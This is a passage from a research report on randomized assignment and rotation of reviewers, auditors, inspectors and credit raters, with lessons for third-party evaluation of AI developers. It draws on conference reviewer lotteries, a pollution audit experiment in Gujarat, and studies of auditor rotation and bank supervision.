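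At TPDP, raising the cap above 0.5 would have left average expertise about the same, apart from a small improvement near 0.75. The lottery there reduced the calculated scores substantially but reported expertise only mildly. At AAAI, a cap of 0.6 or more would have produced slightly more expertise than one between 0.4 and 0.6. The AAAI result depends on the added assumptions, because without them the range of possible answers was too wide to be useful.

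To test whether the method can detect differences in quality, Saveski and colleagues compared the assignment with the highest total score to the one with the lowest, using only reviewer-paper pairs that could have been drawn in the actual lottery. At AAAI, the estimated expertise was about 3.48 for the best assignment and 3.34 for the worst, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. At TPDP, it was roughly 2.67 against 2.58. The method can therefore detect a difference, but it is small even between the best and worst choices among these reviewers. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if a paper went to someone outside that group, who might know nothing about the topic.

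The researchers also used the same data to evaluate the scores. TPDP gave text similarity and bids equal weight. Giving text similarity roughly three to nine times the weight of bids would have improved average expertise, but a smaller increase would have changed little. At AAAI, the effect of raising the weight on text similarity was less clear, though low weights led to worse matches. A conference that runs a lottery can therefore learn how to choose reviewers better next time without a separate experiment.

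### Later methods and their use up to 2026

The original method only checks probabilities against the cap, so it can miss opportunities to add randomness without using less suitable reviewers. If three reviewers are equally good for a paper and the cap is 1/2, a 50–50 split between two of them scores the same as an equal chance for all three. Xu and colleagues fix this by giving each additional bit of probability slightly less credit than the last. One of their formulas replaces a probability *x* in the total with *x* − *βx*², where *β* is a small number. With *β* = 0.1 and three reviewers who all score 1, the 50–50 split totals 0.950 and the three-way split 0.967, so the software spreads the probability across all three.

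On the AAMAS 2015 data, both methods kept 95% of the best total score with a highest assignment probability of 0.80. The original method gave 2,501 reviewer–paper pairs some chance of being assigned, and the new one gave 28,108. With the new method, a dishonest author would have more trouble guessing who will review the paper, and researchers could learn more from the lottery about other ways of assigning reviewers.

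Cui and colleagues add penalties for particular warning signs, such as two reviewers who bid for each other's papers, or past co-authors reviewing the same paper. They tested this on an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers:

| Method | Share of best total score kept | Mutual bidders reviewing each other's papers | Pairs of co-authors on the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | 100% | 86 | 163 |
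| Original lottery, cap 0.9 | 99.9% | 86 | 172 |
| Lottery with penalties, cap 0.9 | 97.4% | 1 | 21 |

A loose cap did not reduce either warning sign, while the penalties removed most cases and lowered the total score by 2.6%. If organisers know what a suspicious pairing looks like, penalising it directly will probably remove more such pairings for the same loss of score than tightening the cap for everyone. The cap is still useful against deals that don't show these warning signs.

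OpenReview, a widely used platform for managing conferences, has offered the original lottery since 2021, and AAAI used it in 2022 and 2023. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, had previously used an assignment without randomness, according to a post on its blog by Xu, Fang and colleagues. NeurIPS adopted the version with diminishing credit in 2024 and 2025. AAAI used the method with penalties for its 2026 conference, citing manipulative bids and the growing number of papers.

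Conference organisers' use of these lotteries shows that they consider the loss of expertise acceptable, but it does not show how much cheating the lotteries prevent. Jecmen and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers were manipulating the assignment. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation study of collusive bidding, reports that earlier work did not trace the effects of collusion from bids through to assignments and reviews.

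### What does not carry over to AI evaluators

The largest difference is the size of the pool. ICLR 2018 had more than two reviewers for every paper, so another suitable reviewer was often available when the best one was not drawn. AI evaluation has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and far fewer in any one specialty. If only one of them can competently test a model's knowledge of virology, the pool for that test is more like the one with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 than like ICLR's. The TPDP workshop, with 35 reviewers, is the closest in size, and its mild loss of reported expertise is encouraging. But its reviewers all came from one research field, and each paper had three of them.

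Reported expertise is also a weak measure of a safety test's quality. A reviewer can feel expert and still miss a serious error, and Saveski and colleagues did not check whether the reviews were right. A more informative way to assess AI evaluators would be to give several groups a model with a known dangerous capability and see which groups find it.

A regulator would also need expertise scores to run this kind of lottery. Conferences can calculate them from thousands of publications and bids, but AI evaluators have no comparable record. Someone would have to judge how good each group is at each kind of test, and developers would have a reason to lobby for lenient groups to get high scores. The cap limits how much a developer can gain from one inflated score, but the lottery would still favour the wrong evaluator up to that limit.

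Finally, an average is less reassuring when there are few draws. With scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 and a cap of 1/2, the expected expertise is 0.60, but half the time an evaluator with a score of 0.3 does the test. A conference with thousands of papers can accept some poor matches, especially if each paper has other reviewers. But if a weak evaluator is the only one to test a dangerous model, a better match for the next model doesn't make up for the poor match.

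## Controlled experiments on assigning and rotating auditors

Auditors face the same conflict of interest as AI evaluators when the company they examine chooses and pays them. Researchers have run experiments on whether auditors report more honestly when someone else assigns them, or when they must change clients after a fixed term. The experiments below concern factory pollution and company accounts, so they show how people respond to an assignment rule, but not how well they would test an AI system.

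### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator.

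*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system with strict rules on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off audit firms that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average, but the measurements for a typical textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up numbers. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

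The three-year limit was a form of rotation, but it didn't keep the audits honest. A plant that had to change its auditor could still pick another lenient one.

### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. It covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group. They made four changes for the treatment plants:

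1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor. They invited every certified firm to take part, and the firms offered more capacity than the study needed.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
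4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also used the repeat readings to judge the accuracy of the auditors' readings. The colleges tested for the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks. Near the end of the second year, they also tested a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants from both groups.

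### Honest reports and cleaner plants

Under the old system, auditors reported far more plants as within the legal limit than actually were. At control plants, 59% of the repeat readings for airborne particles were above the limit, but only 7% of the auditors' readings were. Most auditors reported a figure just below the limit, which presumably looked less suspicious than a very low one.

| Measure | Control plants | Treatment plants |
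|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over true compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The treatment therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors at plants in the treatment group still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

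Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it, so the improvement can't be explained by better firms volunteering for the treatment. This also partly addresses the concern that, in a partial lottery, evaluators will go easy on assigned companies to avoid scaring off companies that still choose their own. These firms were stricter at assigned plants while other plants could still hire them, but those plants may not have known about the strict reports.

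Pollution at treatment plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with control plants. The evidence for this is weaker than for the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty control plants contribute much of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. Water pollution fell clearly, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

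The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% above the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. More accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour only when the plant expected the regulator to act on them. An accurate report on an AI system would likewise do little for safety if nobody could delay or restrict the system's release.

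Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures "far from definitive".

### How much the random draw contributed

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because every plant in the treatment group received all the changes together. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately.

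They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still sell a clean report. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even if some readings were checked. If a lottery assigned auditors but their fee was not regulated, they might be unable to afford the measurements.

There is some evidence on two of the other changes. When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants, after allowing for earlier trends. The other three changes together had raised it by about 0.22 standard deviations at the start of the first year. The estimate for the bonus relies on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed over time, but it suggests the bonus had a large effect.

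The repeat readings may also have improved reporting by themselves. Audit firms reported more accurately at control plants after the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients in that group. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so checking seems to help even without a lottery. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The study provides no such evidence for random assignment. It is good evidence for a package that includes a lottery, but it does not show that the lottery alone caused the whole 80% reduction.

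### What AI evaluators could copy

Some AI tests could have repeat readings like those in Gujarat. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 14 of 40 hacking tasks, a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tasks on the same version of the model with the same computing budget. A large discrepancy would be a reason to examine the evaluator's work more closely.

Many safety judgements have no such check. If one evaluator concludes that a model would not help a novice grow a virus and a second disagrees, that doesn't show which of them is wrong. Paying evaluators to agree with the second opinion could make matters worse, because they would earn more by guessing what other evaluators will say than by reporting an unusual danger. The accuracy bonus, which had the clearest separate effect of any part of the Gujarat package, is therefore the hardest part to copy.

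The experiment also provides little evidence about how much expertise is lost when evaluators are chosen by lottery. The regulator had certified all the auditors and they followed standard procedures, so it probably mattered little which firm took a water sample. Testing a model's knowledge of virology depends much more on who does it.

Another difference is that many Gujarat auditors sold reports for less than the cost of doing the work, so there was a lot to improve. AI evaluators who decline payment and publish their methods probably have less false reporting to eliminate, so the same reform would produce a smaller gain.

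Finally, plants in both groups knew the date of an audit visit in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment that day and switch it off afterwards, regardless of who had chosen the auditor. AI developers can similarly steer a test through the access they give evaluators.

### Rotation in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can change one rule at a time, though the participants are usually students playing simplified games. In *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) compared four sets of rules: no requirements, compulsory retention of the auditor, compulsory rotation, and both together.

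van Elten (2018), in *Essays on Experimental Audit Research*, describes how the game worked. Students played 25 rounds in pairs, one as a manager and the other as an auditor. The manager made an investment, and the auditor privately learned whether it was likely to be profitable and issued a report. Managers gained from favourable reports. An auditor earned a fixed fee each round and kept the job automatically after a favourable report, but the manager could dismiss an auditor who reported low profits, and a dismissed auditor earned nothing for at least one round. Auditors also paid a fine for reports that contradicted what they knew. Under rotation, a pair could stay together for at most four rounds.

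Both sets of rules with rotation made auditors less willing to issue biased reports than the two without it. When managers were free to choose, many kept the same auditor for several rounds. These long relationships led to more favourable reports, but they also led managers to invest more. An AI developer might similarly share more with an evaluator it knows and trusts, so rotation could reduce evaluators' access.

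Wang and Tuttle found a similar effect in 2009 when they had students negotiate the value of an asset. Students playing auditors were less cooperative with their clients when they had to change clients after three rounds. However, van Elten points out that tough bargaining isn't the same as independence, since an auditor may simply dislike losing money. The game also had so few spare auditors that losing a client cost an auditor little.

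Both games automatically assigned auditors to a new client when they reached the limit. Real companies usually choose the next auditor themselves, as the Gujarat plants did. Rotation in the games therefore included some assignment by an outsider, which may explain part of its success.

Experiments with professional auditors support the idea that wanting to be rehired leads auditors to soften their reports, even without a rotation rule. Van Elten describes one by Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez in which auditors prepared to negotiate with a simulated client over eight accounting discrepancies, four of them serious enough to matter. Auditors who had read that the client was inviting bids for the next year's audit raised fewer of the problems. In another, by Chang and Hwang, auditors were more willing to accept aggressive accounting from a client that mattered more to their office's income. Participants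 in these experiments only said what they would do in an imaginary case, and auditors might behave differently in real audits, where they have more to lose.

### When rotation made auditors less careful

In Dopuch and colleagues' game, auditors received their information without having to look for it. Real auditors have to decide how hard to search for problems, and Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey found that rotation can make auditors search less (*The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*, 2015).

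INCP's *Auditor rotation may actually inhibit skepticism* describes an experiment with 226 American college students, whose instructions never mentioned auditing. In each of 20 rounds, a "manager" chose aggressive or conservative reporting and then told the "auditor", truthfully or not, which one they had chosen. The auditor then chose a low-effort or high-effort audit. Low effort was the better choice for the auditor if the manager had reported conservatively and the worse choice otherwise. Half the participants changed partners after every round, and the other half kept the same anonymous partner throughout.

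The researchers also varied how auditors thought about the manager's claim. They asked some to judge how likely the manager was to be honest, and others how likely the manager was to be dishonest. The answer to one question implies the answer to the other, but the second question represents a more sceptical frame of mind.

| Question put to the auditor | Partners | Low-effort audits | Aggressive reports that met a low-effort audit, as a share of all rounds |
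|---|---|---|---|
| Is the manager honest? | Same | 64% | 33% |
| Is the manager honest? | Changing | 53% | 23% |
| Is the manager dishonest? | Same | 54% | 25% |
| Is the manager dishonest? | Changing | 64% | 38% |

The last column shows how often the most important failure occurred, in which a manager reports aggressively and the auditor doesn't look closely. Rotation cut these failures from 33% to 23% among auditors who were asked about honesty, but raised them from 25% to 38% among those asked about dishonesty. The percentages here are from the original 2015 article, to which Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2024) published a one-page correction.

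Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, explain the reversal in terms of confidence. An auditor who knows the manager can think of more reasons to support whichever possibility the question raises, so a question about honesty leads the auditor to trust the manager and relax, while one about dishonesty leads to suspicion and harder work. A newcomer has fewer reasons either way, so the question has less influence. The researchers conclude that telling auditors to look for dishonesty might be a cheaper way to improve audits than making them rotate. Their results fit this conclusion, since sceptical auditors with a constant partner had almost as few failures (25%) as the best group with rotation (23%).

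If the effect carries over to AI, rotation would help most when an evaluator's job is to confirm a developer's claims. It might do harm when the job is to find what the developer has missed or hidden, which is arguably more important. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the students changed partners every round and could learn nothing about a new partner. An AI evaluator might spend several years with a developer before rotating, and its replacement could read its reports.

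The results don't contradict those of Dopuch and colleagues. The manager in this game could not dismiss the auditor, so there was no renewal incentive for rotation to remove. Together, the two experiments suggest that rotation makes auditors more willing to report what they know, but may sometimes make them learn less.

The end of a fixed term can also reduce effort. In *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, Winn ran an experiment with experienced auditors and found that they put in less effort in the year before they had to leave a client. A high risk of inspection by the PCAOB, the body that oversees American auditors, partly offset this decline. Theory predicts the same weakness for any evaluator with a fixed fee and no prospect of renewal.

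### Whether a close relationship can help

Van Elten ran his own experiment with 240 students to study personal relationships between auditors and managers. He added a third player, an investor, whom the auditor was supposed to protect. The investor put money in, the manager proposed how much to return, and the auditor could send the manager messages before approving or rejecting the final offer. Some auditors stayed with the same manager for several rounds and others rotated. Van Elten also varied how much power the auditor had over the manager.

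Auditors who stayed with the same managers formed closer relationships with them, as expected, but they also protected investors better. They looked for solutions that served both sides and were more willing to reject a bad final offer. These benefits disappeared when auditors had too little power.

Most AI evaluators can't stop a release, and many need the developer's permission to test a model at all. They resemble the weak auditors in this experiment, so its findings give little reason to expect that long relationships with developers would make them better at protecting the public.

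Experience may also help auditors resist pressure. Van Elten describes an experiment by Hackenbrack and Nelson in which experienced auditors were stricter with a risky new client than with a safer long-standing one. Brown and Johnstone later found that inexperienced auditors settled on figures more favourable to a risky new client than to a safer long-standing one. Both experiments changed the client's financial condition as well as how long the auditor had known it, so they don't isolate the effect of rotation. But they suggest that replacing an expert with a novice could mean losing some independence as well as knowledge.

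### Bias that auditors don't notice

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction", which holds that professionals are often unaware of how much conflicts of interest have compromised them. On this view, an auditor who depends on a client can come to see the client's position as reasonable, and so write a lenient report without deciding to mislead anyone.

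Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared people's public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party biased both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Because the private judgements matched the public statements, the researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

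This would limit what a payment rule can achieve. An evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the results has less reason to lie, but it may still be biased if it feels it's on the developer's side. Assigning evaluators by lottery could prevent some of these ties from forming before the test.

The American accountants' professional body was more optimistic. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* reports that it acknowledged the pressures on auditors but maintained that they could be independent enough for people to rely on their work. The Gujarat experiment doesn't completely support either side. Auditors that had misreported pollution became much more accurate under new terms, so reform can reduce such bias. But it is hard to invent a pollution reading by accident, while an evaluator can sincerely convince itself that a lenient reading of an ambiguous safety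 test is correct.

Disclosing a conflict may not help much either. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary of an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, investors can't accurately adjust for a conflict they have been told about, and disclosure could even make the auditor more biased. METR is open about its ties to AI companies, but readers can't tell from this how far to discount its findings.

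Researchers disagreed about whether this evidence was strong enough to justify reform. Nelson argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used such arguments to protect a system that paid it well. Laboratory experiments alone can't settle this dispute, because biased judgements in a game don't show how many real audits go wrong.

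## Records from financial auditing, inspection and credit rating

Many countries make large companies change their auditor, or the person leading the audit, after a fixed number of years. Governments also rotate some of their inspectors, and in 2010 the US Congress nearly stopped sellers of complex investments from choosing their own rating agency. Records from these fields cover real firms with money at stake, unlike the laboratory games. But almost nobody assigned the rules at random, so a company that changed its auditor may differ in other ways from one that didn't.

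### Two kinds of rotation

A *partner*, a senior member of the audit firm, leads each large audit. *Partner rotation* replaces that person but keeps the firm, its methods and most of the team. *Firm rotation* replaces the whole firm. Most of the limits below come from *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld, 2020), a study of the European Union's rule and its effects in the Netherlands.

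| Place | Audit firm must change after | Lead partner must change after |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (default) | 10 years | 7 years |
| Netherlands | 10 years | 5 years |
| Italy, 2006–2012 | 9 years | 6 years |
| United States | No limit | 5 years |

EU countries may let a company keep the same audit firm for up to 20 years if it puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. A departing firm must normally wait four years before auditing the company again and give its successor a file of relevant information. The company still chooses the successor, as the Gujarat plants chose their auditors.

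Researchers can't directly observe the quality of an audit, so they use indirect measures, most commonly *abnormal accruals*. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that doesn't match cash received or paid, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet. Managers have some freedom in estimating them. Researchers predict a normal level from the company's circumstances and treat a large difference from it as a sign that managers adjusted the reported profit and the auditor let them. An unusual but honest year can produce the same difference, so this measure is much weaker than the repeat pollution readings in Gujarat.

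### What Italy learned from changing audit firms

Italy has required audit firm rotation since 1975, longer than any other EU country. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) compared the years just before and after a change with other years of an auditor's tenure. In its first year, a new firm charged 16% less than normal and worked 17% more hours, so it earned about 28% less per hour. It then raised its fees enough to more than recover the discount. Departing firms charged 7% more than normal in their final year, though they worked as hard as before.

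The extra hours did not make up for what the new firm didn't know, and the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's tenure. Cameran, Francis and colleagues concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation. However, they compared early and late years under the same nine-year limit. Their comparison shows that earnings quality is lower when an auditor is new, but not how auditors would behave after 20 or 30 years with one client.

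Another Italian study is more favourable to rotation. Italian audit firms served three-year terms, and a company could renew the appointment twice, so an auditor had an incentive to seek renewal in its first two terms but not in its third. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) tested the effect of this incentive on accounting conservatism, which means recognising losses sooner than gains, and found that accounts were more conservative in the last term.

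This is what theory predicts, but the last term also covers years seven to nine, when the auditor knows the client best. An auditor that improves with experience would produce the same pattern even if it never worried about renewal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare equally experienced auditors who can and cannot win another term.

From 2006, Italy required partner rotation as well. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) uses data from 2006 to 2012 to estimate the effects of changing the partner and changing the firm, each with the other held constant. A new partner improved earnings-based measures of audit quality by 26–36%, and a new firm brought no additional improvement. Share prices also followed reported earnings more closely after a change of partner and less closely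 after a change of firm, which suggests that investors trusted the figures less when a new firm had audited them. The effect on share prices disappeared in a comparison of only the year of the change with the year before.

Horton and colleagues explain why partner rotation alone may not be enough. A partner who expects a colleague to take over can hope that the colleague will keep quiet about past mistakes, since exposing them would embarrass their shared employer. If a rival firm will eventually examine the same accounts, both partners have more reason to correct problems early. Partner rotation may therefore depend on firm rotation to work, even if nothing improves in the year the firm changes. Italy never had partner rotation without firm rotation, so its records can't show whether partner rotation would work alone.

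### The first year with a new firm

Many Dutch companies changed auditors early because they expected a national law that the government later dropped. De Jong and colleagues found that 74 of 114 listed companies changed firms at least once between the 2012 and 2016 financial years. Most were anticipating a deadline, so they were less likely to have switched because of a dispute or crisis.

The researchers looked for seven signs of a strict auditor in the annual reports, such as a delayed report or a warning about the accounts. Six had no statistical relationship with rotation. But companies were less likely to issue a profit warning or write down an asset in a departing auditor's last year. The researchers' model implies a chance of about 7%, against 17% in an ordinary year. There is little reason to single out the last year, because the estimate for a new auditor's first year was almost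 identical and fell just short of statistical significance. With seven signs and three special kinds of year to compare, about one such result would also be expected by chance. The difference is therefore weak evidence that departing auditors lose interest.

Evidence for weaker first-year audits in the Netherlands comes mainly from a survey of about 170 auditors, company representatives, regulators and users of accounts. In it, 57% agreed that deficiencies were more likely in the first year after a change of auditor, and only 21% thought the audit was better. These are opinions, and auditors have a commercial interest in long engagements. But some audit firms treated their own unfamiliarity as a risk, listing the first year itself among the most significant matters in at least 17 first-year audits.

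Competition for prestigious clients could make the problem worse. In the first year with a new audit firm, fees fell by an average of 9.4% for companies in the AEX, the index of the 25 largest companies on the Amsterdam exchange, while they rose by 16.3% for other listed companies. At least one company used the change of auditor to cut its audit back to the legal minimum. An AI developer could similarly replace an evaluator on schedule and negotiate a narrower test with the next one.

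A good hand-over file can reduce the loss of knowledge when auditors change. Dutch respondents chose the file more often than any other part of the transition as needing improvement, though one objected that a detailed transition process would undermine the new auditor's fresh perspective. AI evaluators might avoid this problem by handing over tools and technical notes first, and sharing earlier conclusions only after the new evaluator has formed its own.

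The EU also hoped that rotation would bring smaller audit firms into a market that the four largest dominate, but it didn't. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* describes greater independence after the reform but a persistently high market share for the Big Four. Companies often invited smaller firms to compete, but those firms were less likely to take part, or to win, when the company was large or complex. Even when four firms are suitable, a company can have only two or three real options, because a firm that already sells it other services may have a conflict of interest. Rotation in AI would face the same shortage of suitable firms, since a new evaluator may need a security clearance and virology expertise before it can take over.

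### Changing only the partner

American audit firms have rotated partners since the 1970s. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress shortened the maximum term from seven years to five, and the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, lengthened the required break from two years to five. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential regulatory data on 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014. The data included 3,852 changes of partner.

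Gipper and colleagues found that audit quality did not decline over a partner's five-year term and improved little when a new partner took over. They could have detected a change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year, so they probably didn't miss a large effect. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a new partner took over, which could mean that new partners were finding old mistakes.

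The finding of "no decline" may mean that partners don't become lenient with time, or that five years is too short for them to do so. Gipper and colleagues favour the second explanation as one possibility, along with strict American oversight and the risk of lawsuits. Nearly every partner in the data worked under the same five-year limit, so the study can't show what would happen without it.

The study does show how firms limit the disruption when partners change. New partners and their teams worked more hours in the first year, even though fees fell. For large, complex clients, the incoming partner often shadowed the outgoing one before taking over. Similarly, an AI evaluator could have a new lead work alongside the old one on the last model tested before the old lead's term ends.

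Changes of firm, of which Gipper and colleagues recorded 431, were more disruptive. In the first year after a change, inspectors were more likely to find faults in the new firm's audit, and the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls. The inspection findings suggest inexperience, but the reports of weak controls could equally come from the new auditor noticing problems the old one missed. American companies also change firms by choice, often when something has gone wrong, so some of these problems may have existed before the new auditor arrived.

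Chinese studies are more favourable to partner rotation. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used unusually direct data on the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required corrections more often in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year. The departing partner may have required more corrections because a successor would soon see the file.

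Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, found improvements in audit quality for three years after a change of partner at 273 listed Chinese companies. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms, and absent where legal institutions were stronger. This could explain much of the disagreement with the American data, since rotation adds less where courts and inspectors already discipline auditors. AI evaluation resembles the provinces where rotation helped in that it has few such checks, but its pool of evaluators is far more concentrated.

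The Chinese rule had a loophole that let a partner return to a client after two years away. According to *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, the former partner was more likely to return when the client had faced larger corrections just before the two years ended. Returning partners also tended to treat their former clients more favourably. An AI developer could likewise wait out a strict evaluator if the rule let its previous one return soon enough.

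### Why the United States considered firm rotation and dropped it

In August 2011, the PCAOB (2011), which oversees American auditors, asked for public comment on limiting how long a company could keep the same audit firm. In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, its chairman, Doty (2011), presented rotation as a way to counter "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor." The board was considering a limit of ten years, according to IAS Plus' *PCAOB explores mandatory audit firm rotation* (2011).

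Under the proposal, the client would still have paid the auditor and chosen the next one, but no auditor could have kept a client indefinitely. Opponents of such rules replied that a new firm costs more and knows less about the client, and that changing the audit partner is enough.

The House of Representatives voted in July 2013 to stop the board from requiring firm rotation, and the board abandoned the idea in early 2014. Horton and colleagues attribute the decision to political pressure, although their own results, which came years later, partly support it. The EU adopted its rule that same year, after weakening an initial proposal for a six-year limit. American and European regulators therefore reached opposite conclusions when neither had evidence on what firm rotation adds to partner rotation.

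### Inspectors who return to the same site

Unlike a company undergoing a financial audit, an inspected company often has no say in who inspects it. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, healthcare and environmental protection to help design audits of AI. They found that whether the audited party pays typically depends on whether the auditor is a public agency or a private body. Agencies have few inspectors, so they often choose sites based on complaints or risk instead of visiting every one.

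In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when a team member had visited the factory before, and also when the factory rather than its customer paid for the audit. Repeat visits were not random, and a factory might have fixed what the auditor found the first time. But more experienced and better-trained teams reported more violations, so general experience and familiarity with one factory seemed to have opposite effects.

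A specialised evaluator, such as a virology group, gains the kind of experience that helped factory auditors by testing models from many developers. If it tests the same developer's models repeatedly, it gains some of that experience but also the familiarity that was associated with fewer reported violations. An assignment rule could preserve the experience and limit the familiarity by moving experts between developers, provided there are enough developers and experts.

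Fewer reported violations could still mean that a factory had improved. To reduce this ambiguity, Ball, Siemsen and Shah examined product recalls after inspections of American medical device plants in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017). The risk of a recall was higher when the inspector had visited the plant before. If returning inspectors had found few problems because the plants were good, recalls should have been rare. The US Food and Drug Administration, not the plants, employed and paid the inspectors, so an incentive to win repeat business can't explain the result. The main confounder is that the agency may have sent experienced inspectors back to the plants that worried it most.

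*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites nuclear power and banking as precedents for placing evaluators inside AI companies, and recommends that such assessments run continuously. In both industries, the government has worried about how continuous contact affects inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant and has long limited an assignment to seven years. When an inspector leaves, the successor inherits the commission's records and methods. The term limit reflects what the commission considers prudent and isn't evidence that longer assignments make inspectors lenient.

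The largest American banks also have examiners who work on site, and agencies rotate the people in charge, typically after about five years. A senior examiner must also wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they examined. Rotation alone doesn't address the possibility that examiners may hope the bank will hire them when they leave. These rules didn't prevent deference to banks before the 2008 crisis. David Beim, a finance professor whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked to review its supervision, reported in 2009 that its staff had been too reluctant to challenge the banks they oversaw.

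Smaller American banks provide a much better test, because federal and state regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, usually every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this schedule in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare the ratings that the two kinds of regulator gave the same bank. Neither the bank nor the regulators chose whose turn it was, which removes most of the selection problem.

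When federal and state examiners took turns inspecting the same banks, federal examiners downgraded them almost twice as often. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades at their next turn. More banks failed in states where the gap was larger. Because the examiners alternated, outsiders could see that state examiners were more lenient, which they could not have learned if each bank had kept the same regulator. But alternating didn't make the state examiners stricter. A fixed rotation of AI evaluators could also reveal which ones are lenient, if each evaluator covers several developers and somebody compares the results.

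### Shopping and flattery in credit ratings

Credit rating agencies face the incentives that the shopping models describe, and their forecasts can be checked against whether bonds default. The records show that it matters who pays. S&P charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging bond issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level once issuers did. The ratings rose mainly for bonds that were expected to bring S&P higher fees or had weaker credit. The comparison with Moody's rules out most explanations that involve the economy or the bonds, but S&P could have changed something else at the same time.

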